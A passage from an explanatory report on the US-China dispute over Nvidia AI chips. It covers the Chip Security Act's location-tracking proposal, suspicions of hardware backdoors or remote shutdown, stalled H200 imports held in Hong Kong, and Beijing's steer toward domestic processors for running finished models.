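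Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, gave a different account in November. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article in which Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. If Foster is right, this supports the Chinese regulator's claim that tracking technology was mature. But his account covers only tracking that Nvidia could add to its chips, not remote shutdown or what the H20 contained.

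The strictest option in the bill would make a GPU signal its location when it comes online. An operator who blocked accelerators from sending anything outside the cluster would have to make an exception for that signal. Buyers would then have to trust that the signal carried only the chip's location.

By late 2026 the dispute had moved to the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip that the United States had begun letting approved Chinese companies buy. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. The article, from Reuters, attributes Beijing's reluctance to concern about relying on US technology and doesn't mention backdoors. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China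 and had no current plans to resume, but AsiaOne reports that she gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in China in the previous quarter.

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product. Suspicion of a backdoor therefore probably influenced private buyers less than it did the Chinese government, which also wanted to promote domestic chips.

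According to AsiaOne, officials told companies in 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training but should favor Chinese processors for running finished models. Whatever the motive, this division limits the damage a remote shutdown could do. If the Nvidia chips stopped, training would be delayed, but services running on Chinese processors could continue.
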